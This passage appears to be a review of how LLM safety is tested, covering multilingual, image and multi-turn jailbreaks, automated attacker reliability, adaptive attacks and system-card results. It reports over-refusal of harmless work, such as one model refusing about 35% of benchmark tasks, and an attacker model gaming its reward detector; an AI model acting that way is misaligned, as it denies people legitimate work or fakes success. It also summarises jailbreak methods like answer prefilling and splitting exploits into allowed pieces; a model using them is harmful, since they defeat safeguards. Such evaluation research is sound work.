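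Spanish and English share a script and both have plenty of training text. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, tested 12 languages with several scripts. PALO, a small open model, gave unsafe answers to as many as 35% of requests with harmful English words in a picture, but to 0% to 4% when the words were in Bengali, Hindi or Urdu. It also refused almost none of the requests in those scripts, because it couldn't read the words and often described imaginary scenes instead.

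Qwen3-VL, which had multilingual data throughout its training, did refuse harmful pictures in other scripts. Typed requests got unsafe answers 3% of the time in English and 16% in Bengali. When the harmful words were in pictures, the unsafe rate was between 5% and 16% for every combination of languages tested. Even if the rate for English pictures was only 5%, the odds method would predict about 24% for Bengali pictures, which is above the highest rate measured, so the two changes partly cancelled. A model's ability to read other scripts in pictures therefore doesn't guarantee that the effects of language and images compound.

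*Lingua-SafetyBench* (Shi, Shao and colleagues, 2026), a larger benchmark, tested 11 open models in ten languages. When the harm was mainly in the picture, attacks succeeded more often in English and Chinese (34.4%) than in the other eight languages (31.7%). When it was mainly in the text, they succeeded less often in English and Chinese (44.1%) than in the other eight (47.9%). This small reversal may come partly from the requests themselves, which differ between the two halves of the benchmark. Not every model showed it, since attacks on Qwen3-VL succeeded more often in the other eight languages in both halves.

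Differences in how well models read text in images help explain why these results differ. Derner and Batistič tested only languages written in the Latin script. A model that can read English text in images can probably read these languages too, so gaps in its safety training can show up. If the script is unfamiliar, the model may be unable to read the request at all. *PHANTOM* (2026), a dataset of attacks that combine images and text, similarly reports that translation makes models more vulnerable only when they still understand the attack.

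### Several turns in several languages

*Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues, 2025) introduces MM-ART, an Amazon system that combines translation with conversation. An attacker model reads a translation of the target's last reply and writes the next message in English, which software then translates into the target's language. Each conversation lasts five turns, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judges the replies in English.

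The paper's headline figures are relative increases in success rate of 71% after five turns in English and up to 195% in other languages. For the four larger models, the success rate in English rose 15 points, from 21% at the first turn to 36% by the fifth. In Japanese it rose from 34% to 62%. The 195% figure compares the fifth turn in Japanese with the first turn in English, so it includes the effects of both language and conversation.

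The averages for all six models show how much the verdict depends on the scale. The last three columns predict each five-turn rate from the rise in English:

| Language | First turn | By the fifth turn | Adding points | Multiplying odds | Multiplying rates |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| English | 23.6% | 40.9% | – | – | – |
| Spanish | 22.8% | 44.7% | 40.1% | 39.8% | 39.5% |
| French | 24.4% | 48.5% | 41.7% | 42.0% | 42.3% |
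| German | 27.7% | 53.0% | 45.0% | 46.2% | 48.0% |
| Arabic | 34.3% | 59.0% | 51.6% | 53.9% | 59.4% |
| Hindi | 38.3% | 65.8% | 55.6% | 58.2% | 66.4% |
| Japanese | 42.2% | 71.1% | 59.5% | 62.1% | 73.1% |

Every language shows compounding when the tester predicts the combined effect by adding percentage points or multiplying odds. When the tester multiplies rates instead, the compounding disappears for Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, which have the highest attack success rates. It is more direct to compare only the conversations that were still safe after the first turn. About 23% of those in English and 50% in Japanese had failed by the fifth turn, so extra turns were more dangerous in Japanese whether or not that counts as compounding.

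Some of the apparent compounding could be measurement error. A conversation counts as a success once the judge flags any reply, so if the judge wrongly flagged translated Japanese more often, false successes would accumulate faster over multiple turns. The choice of judge did affect the results, as Llama Guard 3 counted only a fifth to a quarter as many successes as Claude.

If language and multiple turns do compound each other, first-turn refusals may explain part of the effect. Attacks succeeded in only 6.6% of conversations where the target refused the opening message, compared with 54.7% of all conversations. The attacker did best when the model had started to engage, so a language with fewer initial refusals would leave more conversations in which later turns could succeed. All six models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

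### Pictures across several turns

Studies that combine images with conversation usually vary only one of the two. Mehrabi and colleagues ran three-turn attacks with FERRET, Meta's attacker that mixes text and images. These attacks succeeded 15.3% of the time on Claude 3 Haiku, 18.7% on GPT-4o and 21.7% on Llama 4 Maverick. Single-turn attacks, which they also tried on Maverick, succeeded 13.7% of the time.

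Those rates came from an automatic judge. People who labelled samples of the Maverick conversations found 6% of the single-turn attacks successful and 27.4% of the three-turn ones, so extra turns added 21 points by the human labels, compared with 8 by the automatic judge. Showing the attacker only its earlier successes, rather than a random mixture of successes and failures, raised the three-turn rate from 21.7% to 33.0%. The test had no text-only version, so we can't tell from the results whether extra turns help more when the attack includes pictures.

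In *MTMCS-Bench*, Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026) made the opposite comparison. They wrote three-turn conversations about 752 photographs, then made text-only versions that described each scene. In the unsafe conversations, the user either reveals a harmful purpose gradually or states it at the start and then asks innocent-sounding questions. GPT-5 mini scored the responses for safety from 1 to 5. GPT-5.2 averaged 3.40 when the purpose emerged gradually and 4.50 when the user stated it first.

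Liu and colleagues compared the picture and text versions on three models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Llama 3.2 90B were more cautious when given the photograph, while the results for a small LLaVA model were mixed. This is evidence against a general rule that pictures make conversations more dangerous. But every conversation had three turns, so the comparison doesn't show how the effect of a picture changes as a conversation continues.

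Testing whether images and multiple turns compound one another requires the same requests in four conditions: one turn with text, one turn with an image, several turns with text and several turns with an image. Neither study has all four, and combining their results wouldn't make up for the missing conditions because the studies used different requests, models and judges.

### Testing a sample of the combinations

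The number of conversations needed to test every combination grows quickly. Derner and Batistič's seven languages, four delivery methods and three models make 84 combinations, which required 35,280 conversations with three samples of 140 requests. Adding three input lengths and three kinds of conversation would multiply that number by nine, to 317,520, with only one response to each.

A tester can cover much of this with fewer combinations. Suppose a test of one model has ten languages, four delivery methods, three lengths and three kinds of conversation, which makes 360 combinations. Pairwise testing, a method from software engineering, selects combinations so that every pair of settings appears at least once. Pairing every language with every delivery method takes at least 40 combinations, and the tester can include every other pair by rotating the lengths and kinds of conversation among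 those 40.

This design works well for finding a failure that depends on two settings, such as Slovenian and a picture, as long as the other settings don't suppress it. It is much less reliable for failures that need three, because there are 120 ways to combine a language, a delivery method and a kind of conversation, and the 40 tests cover only a third of them. If a failure needs one exact setting of all four factors, there is a one-in-nine chance that the sample includes that combination.

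Measuring interactions also takes more data than finding failures. If only one tested combination includes both Slovenian and pictures, and it also has a long input, the tester can't tell whether the length caused a failure there. In this example, a statistical model with every separate effect and every two-way interaction would have 96 unknowns, so it needs at least 96 different combinations, even if there are no three-way interactions. With 40 combinations, the tester can estimate the separate effects only by assuming that there are no interactions, which is what the tester is trying to find out.

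A smaller test can still rank models well. *VISTA-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models translate text in images across 22 languages, has a compact version that ranked the tested models in the same order as the full set. But a ranking depends on average performance, so a smaller test could rank models correctly and still miss the one weak combination an attacker needs.

One compromise is to run the 40 combinations first, then test the most worrying ones in full, changing one setting at a time and then two together. The second round should use new requests, because the combination with the highest success rate of the 40 probably ranked first partly by luck, and reusing the same requests would make the compounding look larger than it is.

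## How reliable are automated attackers?

All of these tests depend on the attacker. If every attack on the paper-boat chatbot fails, the chatbot may be safe, but the attacker may also have wandered off the subject, sent fifty versions of one weak idea, or missed something that a skilled person would have tried. An attack success rate can't tell these apart, so testers need separate measures of the attacker:

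| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| Does it get the same result when rerun? | Standard deviation of the success rate across complete reruns |
| Does it keep to its goal? | Share of its messages that pursue the assigned goal |
| Does it find varied failures? | Number of distinct combinations of harm and strategy among its successes |
| Does it find what skilled people find? | Share of the failures people found that it also finds |

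An attacker can do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, one that always sends the same successful message is perfectly repeatable but finds only one failure.

### Running the same test again

Resending saved attacks usually gives nearly the same result. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* reports that randomness in the models changed success rates by at most 1 to 3 percentage points. On a commercial service, though, the target may change. After researchers published a set of GCG prompts, the prompts' success rate on GPT models fell to about 5%, probably because of safety patches.

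A live attacker writes new messages on every run, so its results vary more. In *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026), researchers ran six tests three times each with identical settings, and the success rate had an average standard deviation of 7.1 points. If $s$ is that standard deviation and each of two attackers gets $n$ runs, the difference between their average rates has a standard deviation of

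$$s\sqrt{2/n}.$$

With one run each, this is about 10 points, so chance could easily produce a gap of almost 20. With four runs each, it is about 5. Judging from the reported rates, each rerun probably covered only six to ten tasks, so a single task could move the rate by 10 points or more. The full test had 320 tasks per model, so its rates should be steadier.

*Large Empirical Case Study* (2026) found larger variation with Go-Explore, a search method that resumes from promising earlier states. The number of problems it found ranged from 0 to 16 across five random seeds, which fix a program's random choices. The seed affected the results more than the setting under study. The average seemed to settle after three or four seeds, but five seeds are weak evidence of this because each new result has less weight in a running average.

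### The TEMPEST replication

Repeating an attack on new models, with a new attacker and judge, is a harder test of its reliability. *Tempest* (Zhou and Arel, 2025) describes an attacker that holds several conversations with the target at once, scores each reply for harm, drops the unpromising conversations and reuses tactics that worked. On GPT-4, the attack succeeded 41% of the time with one conversation and 97% with five. An AI research system ran the experiments and wrote the paper, and people checked the results.

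*Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (Young, December 2025) ran a modified version of the code on ten newer models, using the same 100 JailbreakBench requests.

| | Zhou and Arel | Young |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B | Ten newer models, up to a trillion parameters |
| Attacker | Mixtral | DeepSeek V3.1 |
| Main judge | GPT-4 | DeepSeek V3.1 |
| Messages tried at each step | 5 | 6 |
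| Turns per conversation | Up to 5 | Up to 5 |
| Average queries per request | 44 to 52 | 1 to 80 to the target |
| Attack success rate | 92% to 100% | 42% to 100% |

Six of the ten models had success rates of 96% or more, close to the original results. The other four were more resistant, with rates of 78% and 73% for OpenAI's two open models, 55% for MiniMax M2 and 42% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The study shows that the method still works on many newer models, but it does not show that the original figures would recur, because Young tested none of the original targets.

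It also shows less about long conversations than its name suggests. Mistral Large 3 complied with the first message on all 100 requests, and attacks on three other models took fewer than two turns on average. One message from a strong attacker was usually enough for these models, so searching through several conversations could have helped little.

DeepSeek V3.1 was the attacker, the main judge and one of the targets. As a check, Young had Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, judge 500 of the conversations. The two judges agreed on 78.8% of them, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.537. DeepSeek judged 74 conversations harmful that Llama Guard did not, and the reverse happened in 32, so DeepSeek's rate on this sample was 8.4 points higher. If DeepSeek counted too many successes, the models look less safe than they are, though Young calls the difference a conservative bias that strengthens the findings.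 No human labels show which judge was more accurate.

An error of that size couldn't explain the gap between Kimi K2 (97%) and Kimi K2 Thinking (42%). Young attributes the gap to extended reasoning, but Moonshot released the two as separate models, so differences in training may also have contributed.

### Does the attacker keep to its goal?

An attacker that refuses to attack makes its target look safer, as happened when Claude was the attacker in *MultiTurnPSB*. In preliminary tests for *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026), GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write an attack. Owiredu-Ashley therefore trained a version of Llama 3.1 70B to write them, using examples of single-message attacks.

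In trial conversations of 30 turns, this attacker began to drift from its task after about 15. By turns 20 to 30, it was thanking the target for its thoughtful insights and no longer asking for anything harmful. Owiredu-Ashley suggests that the target's polite replies, which made up more and more of the conversation, gradually led the attacker to adopt the same tone. A judge would score the rest of such a conversation as safe, even though the attack had stopped.

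For the main test, Owiredu-Ashley cut the conversations to ten rounds and told the attacker not to copy the target's tone. The attacker pursued five goals against Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, with one conversation per goal for each model. Four of the 15 conversations (26.7%) ended in a jailbreak, three on the first message and one on the second. The attacker still refused three times, always against Gemini, so about 112 of 115 rounds (97%) contained a message to the target. The study didn't measure how many of those messages pursued the goal, so 97% is an upper limit on the share of rounds that did.

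Fifteen conversations are too few to establish much about rates. The 95% Wilson interval for 4 out of 15 is 11% to 52%, and it assumes the conversations are independent, although all three models faced the same five goals. Claude's rate was 40% and the other two models' rates were 20% each, a difference of one conversation. The test does show that each model could produce at least one of the forbidden answers.

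The targets also refused more firmly in later rounds, and Owiredu-Ashley suggests they may have detected the attack. An attacker known to weaken in long conversations could produce the same pattern.

The three target models also served as judges, scoring each reply from 1 (a firm refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Most of their disagreements were about whether a refusal was firm or soft, which doesn't affect the success rate, and all three agreed on the four jailbreaks. But in several other rounds, a single judge would have reached a different verdict from the panel.

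Training can also teach an attacker to score well without achieving its goal. In an early experiment, Padmakumar and colleagues tried to train an attacker to obtain malware, but the detector they used to reward it only checked whether the reply contained code. So the attacker learned to ask vaguely for a script. Anyone who didn't read the replies would see only a high success rate.

### Goals absent from training

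Wallace and colleagues want an automated attacker to be a "drop-in" tester for new models and situations. To see whether part of this is achievable, Padmakumar and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on one set of goals described in ordinary language, then tested it on other goals that content-safety datasets rarely cover.

| Goals | Before training | After training | Judge |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Used in training | 33.9% | 85.0% | Language model with a rubric |
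| Not used in training | 20.9% | 29.4% | Programmed detectors |

The 85% and 29% rates come from different judges, so the gap between them does not show how much ability the attacker lost on new goals. It is safer to compare each rate with the one before training, which used the same judge. Training added 51 points on familiar goals and 8.5 on new ones, so some of the skill carried over, but most of the measured gain did not.

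Another version of the attacker, trained against a different target, reached 37.8% on the new goals. But the researchers had chosen the 29.4% version based only on results on familiar goals, as a tester would have to without results on the new ones. On some new goals, success peaked after the first of three passes through the training data, which suggests that further training made the attacker too specialized.

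Flawed instructions and detectors caused some of the failures recorded on new goals. For a few goals, the model that prepared the attacker's instructions left out a detail that the detector required, so the attacker pursued a slightly different goal and scored zero. The detectors also missed some successes, such as code in languages they didn't recognize.

### Many attacks or many rewordings?

Padmakumar and colleagues measured variety by turning each successful attack into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then comparing every pair. If $e_i$ is the list for attack $i$, the average similarity of $n$ attacks is

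$$\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j),$$

where a value near 1 means that the attacks are nearly the same. The untrained model's successful attacks were slightly more varied than those of the best trained attackers. Adding a reward for variety raised both variety and success on new goals in one experiment, but in another it made training collapse.

An attacker can also earn such a reward without finding anything new. *PIPETTE* (2026) found that attackers trained for prompt injection could earn it by rewording a few strategies, and that their coverage of unseen attacks levelled off during training. Updating the defending model doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), doing so delayed the loss of attacker diversity, but the difference had disappeared by the 24th round of training.

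Counting strategies is more informative than comparing wording. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) counts how many combinations of risk category and strategy its attacks cover, and the number kept rising as the system generated more attacks. Such a count depends on the list of categories, so it can't reveal a kind of attack missing from the list.

Repeatability and variety can also conflict. In a related test, *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) had models repeatedly attack the same deliberately insecure computer system. Gemini Flash-Lite fully succeeded in 85% of runs and GPT-4o mini in 56%, but GPT-4o mini took 98 different paths in 100 runs. Gemini Flash-Lite would be better for checking whether a known hole is still open, and GPT-4o mini for finding new ones.

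### How instructions change what a red team finds

Even a fully automated test begins with instructions that a person wrote. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 examples of red teaming and found that instructions ranged from a single line to hundreds of words. Some instructions defined harm in detail, while others did not define it at all.

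To test how much this matters, they took five instruction texts from real exercises and had a model rewrite each for three kinds of harm (to people's autonomy, bodies or minds) at three levels of detail, which gave 45 sets of instructions. The same attacker used each set to write 100 attacks, refined them with PAIR and sent them to five open models. A judge scored the 20,812 usable responses.

| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
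|---|---|
| Detail about the harm | Low 18.3%, medium 16.1%, high 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definition of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

The most specific instructions worked best for psychological harm, but for physical harm the success rate fell as instructions became more specific, from 13.9% to about 5% on GLM-5.2. Feffer and colleagues suggest that naming a severe physical harm triggered refusals that a vaguer instruction avoided. A team that tested only the most specific physical-harm instructions would have thought GLM-5.2 much safer.

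The results for examples and definitions are less certain. The researchers assigned the kind of harm and level of detail, but the other properties came with the five original texts, which also differed in other ways. Running thousands of attacks doesn't solve this problem, because there are still only five texts to compare. The main patterns held when an unnamed frontier model replaced the attacker or served as a target, but those tests used the same five texts.

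In Feffer and colleagues' statistical model, a typical change in the kind of harm multiplied the odds of success by 1.24, and a typical change of target model by 1.31. These changes would raise a 17% success rate to about 20% and 21%, respectively. Feffer and colleagues conclude that the focus of an exercise matters nearly as much as the model under test. But three of their five targets were Mistral models, and rates in Young's test ranged from 42% to 100%, so the choice of model would probably matter more in a broader sample. The study is still a good reason to publish the instructions, or at least describe them, alongside a success rate.

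### Fixed attacks, adaptive attacks and people

A weak attacker can make a defence look much stronger than it is. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, using fixed lists of known attacks or general-purpose searches that ignored the defence. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence and gave them plenty of computing power, most success rates rose above 90%. For one defence, the rate rose from 2% to 96%.

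A fixed list of attacks can also make a model with no added defence look safer than it is. GPT-5 Mini resisted a standard fixed attack every time, but an adaptive search succeeded in 75% of cases.

The figures above 90% are success rates for determined attackers with large budgets, so they shouldn't be read as estimates of how often ordinary misuse would succeed. Nasr and colleagues also chose the attack they thought most likely to work on each defence and used different benchmarks, so the rates can't be used to rank the defences. A defence that withstands their automated attacks can't be considered secure either, because a better attacker might still break it.

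Skilled people found weaknesses that an automated search missed. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with over 500 participants and \$20,000 in prizes, then compared the results with those of their automated search on the 29 scenarios that both attempted. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them, using up to 800 queries per scenario.

The comparison favours people in one respect, because many of them attempted each scenario while the automated search had a single run. The search's results varied greatly between runs, so several runs might have narrowed the gap. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, only about two more scenarios than the search, and the search beat the other two. The comparison is therefore strong evidence that a large group of people outperforms one automated run, but weak evidence that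 a single expert does. All 29 scenarios involved prompt injection, so the ranking may differ for jailbreaks.

In *Organization Matters* (2025), 11 of 15 professional red teamers said they had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on the ones available. Automated attackers have improved since then, and GPT-Red succeeded far more often than human testers in a replica of a prompt injection contest. But an automated attacker with a higher success rate can still miss failures that people find, so a comparison should also report how many scenarios only the human testers broke.

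## What do tests of released models report and omit?

Developers usually publish a system card when they release a model. This is a long document describing the tests they ran beforehand. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, is more than 200 pages long. The two share the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards on subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic announced their successors in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

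Anthropic's basic safety test consists of single harmful messages in 16 policy areas and seven languages (Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian). A matching test uses sensitive but harmless requests on the same subjects. Anthropic ran both tests through the API that other companies' software uses, without a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation). It also ran them on its chat site, with the system prompt that customers get there.

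| Model | Harmful answers: API | Harmful answers: chat site | Harmless requests refused: API | Harmless requests refused: chat site |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Mythos 5 | 2.91% | – | 0.03% | – |

Fable 5.1 gave harmful answers 11 times as often on the API as on the chat site. Its rate was the worst of the five models on the API and nearly tied for the best on the chat site, so a reader who saw only the API results would rank the models very differently from one who saw only the chat site results.

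Some of these failures are debatable. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on the API came from questions about illegal drugs. In one case, the model refused to give a dose but explained how to make an injection safer. Anthropic deliberately graded strictly and counted many such answers as harmful.

Anthropic also tests conversations. Its policy experts specify a user's persona and tactics, and Claude Opus 4.6 plays that user. In the child safety tests on the API, Fable 5.1 handled 99.90% of single harmful requests safely but behaved appropriately throughout only 84% of conversations (±6 points). On the chat site, it behaved appropriately throughout every conversation. Anthropic graded the conversations with a separate rubric, so the extra turns may not explain the whole drop on the API. But in other areas, its reviewers saw the model weaken over long conversations, sometimes by relaxing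 a limit it had already set.

### Trends within one developer's tests

A developer can show that a new model is safer than an old one by giving both the same test. Anthropic regularly updates its tests, so the scores of older models change from one card to the next. A difference between a score in the September card and one in an earlier card may therefore come from the change in the test.

Anthropic avoided this problem in its test of cybersecurity jailbreaks. The attacker is a model without safeguards that can call the target up to 400 times. It is told when the target's safeguards block a message, and it can return to an earlier point and try something else. A program then checks whether the attack works on an isolated computer. After removing two tasks and adding seven, Anthropic reran the test on the new model and three older ones, with eight runs each. Fable 5.1 was about as robust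 as Fable 5.

OpenAI reports a larger change in its own cybersecurity jailbreak tests, where GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%. This is good evidence of progress on those tests, but OpenAI trained Astra with new methods for resisting attacks, and the gain may be smaller on attacks unlike those used in training. These refusal rates can't be compared with any of Anthropic's rates because the requests and attacks were different.

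Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning to its alignment section that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

### Refusals of harmless requests

A chatbot that refused every question would get a perfect score on any test made up only of forbidden requests. Testers also need harmless requests on similar subjects to find out whether a model can tell the two apart. Anthropic found that, in its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in both respects when tested on difficult requests from real conversations and human red teaming.

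Whether a stricter setting is worthwhile depends on how many requests are harmful. Suppose Fable 5.1 receives 10,000 sensitive requests, of which 100 are harmful, and the rates in the table hold. On the API, it would give about five harmful answers and refuse no harmless requests. On the chat site, it would give at most one harmful answer and refuse about 34 harmless requests. Refusing those 34 requests is worthwhile if the five harmful answers would help someone build a weapon, but not if they would only contain bad language.

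Anthropic combines the results for the seven languages into one figure. The overall refusal rate for harmless requests on the API was 0%, so no single language could have had a high rate. The overall rate of harmful answers was 5.33%, which could include a much higher rate in one language. If the languages had equal weight, for example, the rate could be 4% in six of them and 13.3% in the seventh. None of the seven is a low-resource language, so the results also don't show whether Fable 5.1 would refuse harmless questions in Yoruba or Zulu, which is worth checking because Lee and colleagues saw extra refusals in Korean.

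Users of the finished product may get far more refusals than these tests suggest. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, evaluators running Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks, reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. The system flagged science questions as biology or cybersecurity and passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The testing company Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused almost every biology and cybersecurity question.

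Anthropic's figure for Fable 5 on the API is 0.01%. The results are compatible because Anthropic tested the model without the product's extra safeguards, and the requests were different. Anthropic acknowledges that those safeguards block some legitimate work, and reports that Fable 5.1's safeguards are wrongly triggered less often than Fable 5's were at launch, but more often than Opus 5's.

### What the tester is allowed to control

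A user of a chat site can write only the user's messages. A developer using an API can often write the system prompt too, and some APIs let the developer prefill the start of the model's answer. FAR.AI has tested two leading Chinese models with these kinds of access.

Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, sent DeepSeek-V4-Pro requests for help with terrorism, cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model refused every request that they made directly. They then tried three attacks:

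| What the attacker had to control | Time needed | Success rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| User's message | 15 minutes | 100% |
| User's message and system prompt | 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| User's message, system prompt and start of the answer | 150 minutes | 99.6% |

The attack that needed the least access, a public jailbreak written for the earlier model DeepSeek-V3.2, worked every time without changes, so extra access made no difference. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so the jailbreak got past refusals without ruining the answers. Struppek and colleagues don't give the number of requests or describe their judge, but their results are still strong evidence that DeepSeek hadn't fixed a known weakness.

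Access may matter more for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, found that it complied with 0.3% of direct requests. When they started each of its answers with the same short text, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4%. A tester limited to user messages couldn't have run that attack and might have concluded that the model was very safe. But the comparison is between an attack and no attack, so it doesn't show how much of the increase came from the extra access. Measuring that would also require the success rate of the best attack that uses only user messages.

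How much access a tester needs depends on which attackers the tester is worried about. A company can stop its customers from writing the start of the model's answer, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro can control its entire input, and the developer can't fix copies already downloaded.

Attackers can also use a second model. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs, which spent about 74 hours trying to make Fable 5.1 reproduce known software exploits. It sent more than 6,500 requests and never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In ten sessions, the testers split a task into smaller requests that Anthropic's policy allows, without revealing the target or the goal. In four of those sessions, they got a working exploit with the help of a weaker model. A judge that scored Fable 5.1's answers one at a time could have approved all of them. Anthropic expects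 that weaker models could achieve comparable results without Fable 5.1, but it doesn't report a test of this.

### Cisco's comparison of 15 closed models

Developers choose their own tests, so comparing companies requires an outsider who gives every model the same one. In 2026 Cisco, which sells AI security products, compared 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. It used 30,090 single-turn prompts (2,006 per model) and 1,456 multi-turn conversations. These are some of the attack success rates:

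| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---:|---:|
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Claude models (range for five) | 2.19–3.64% | 11.16–16.20% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |

Every model failed in some conversations, and the models ranked differently in the two tests. Settings also affected the results. Multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded 88.30% of the time with reasoning turned off and 43.47% with it turned on. A result that gives only the model's name could therefore be off by a factor of two for someone using a different setting.

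Cisco concludes that a single-turn attack success rate is a poor guide to how a model will withstand a persistent attacker. The change in the models' ranking between the two tests supports this, but the size of each model's gap between single-turn and conversation rates is harder to interpret. Attacks on Nova 2 Lite succeeded much less often in conversations. Extra turns shouldn't weaken a capable attacker, who can always start with the message that would have worked alone, so the two tests probably differed in their requests or attacks as well as in length. Many of the single-turn failures also involved profanity or specialized advice, which a conversation test might cover less.

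Cisco's sample is also effectively smaller than its attack count, because attacks in the same conversation probably tend to succeed or fail together. Cisco counts 6,986 attacks within the 1,456 conversations, or about 466 attacks in 97 conversations per model. Its rates appear to be shares of attacks (GPT-5.4's 24.68%, for instance, is 115 out of 466). If the correlation within a conversation were 0.5, 466 attacks would carry about as much information as 161 independent ones. Nova 2 Lite's lead of 3.3 points over the best Claude model could easily be due to chance, but the gap between Claude and Gemini 3 Pro is far too large for that.

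Cisco argues that companies need protection outside the model, such as filters and monitoring, and mentions its own product, AI Defense. It may be right, since Anthropic's much better results with a system prompt show that measures outside the model can help. But Cisco's comparison didn't test any filters, so it doesn't show how well they work or how many harmless requests they would block.

### Ranking models by the cost of a jailbreak

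FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) ranks four models by how much an attacker would have to spend to find a reusable jailbreak. The researchers broke known jailbreaks into parts, had a program recombine them, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to the models under identical conditions. They called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area.

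For Grok 4.5, an attack that worked in every area cost \$58 to find, and one for cybersecurity alone cost \$24. Finding an attack on Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than \$300. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one by this method would cost more than \$14,000.

This is better evidence for a ranking than rates from separate system cards. The gap between the two pairs of models is so large that small errors in judging are unlikely to reverse it. The results can't show which of the top two is safer, because neither broke. The cutoff also hides some differences, since a jailbreak that worked on 70% of requests would leave a model's price unchanged. FAR.AI's prices assume a low-effort attacker, and for some models an expert found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

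The announcement gives no refusal rates for harmless requests. Claude Fable 5, one of the two strongest models in this ranking, reportedly refused 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam. A ranking that also counted refusals of harmless requests might look different.

### Missing results

The table covers Anthropic's tests of harmful requests and cybersecurity jailbreaks, along with the public summaries by Cisco and FAR.AI. Cisco's comparison and the leaderboard also have longer technical reports.

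| | Anthropic, Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | Cisco, 15 models (2026) | Struppek and colleagues, DeepSeek (May 2026) | *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Seven, combined | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Image input | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Input length | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
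| Single and multi-turn results | Both, number of turns not reported | Both | Not reported | Not reported |
| Attacker's budget | 400 calls in the jailbreak test | Not reported | 15 to 150 minutes | Cost in dollars |
| Judge accuracy | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Harmless requests refused | Reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

The lowest rates are hard to interpret without knowing the judge's accuracy. If a judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 200, those errors alone could produce the 0.47% rate measured for Fable 5.1 on the chat site.

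Even a perfect result can be hard to interpret if the report omits how many attempts the attacker was allowed. The security company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker against Fable 5.1 with 100 harmful questions and got no useful information from any of them. The 95% Wilson interval for the attacker's success rate is 0% to 3.7%, but Anthropic doesn't report how many attempts the attacker made per question.

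Readers may also want to know what test result would have changed a developer's decision to release a model. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticizes the biology tests in Anthropic's next system card on this point. He agrees with Anthropic that the model falls short of the company's higher risk threshold, but asks what score would have crossed it.
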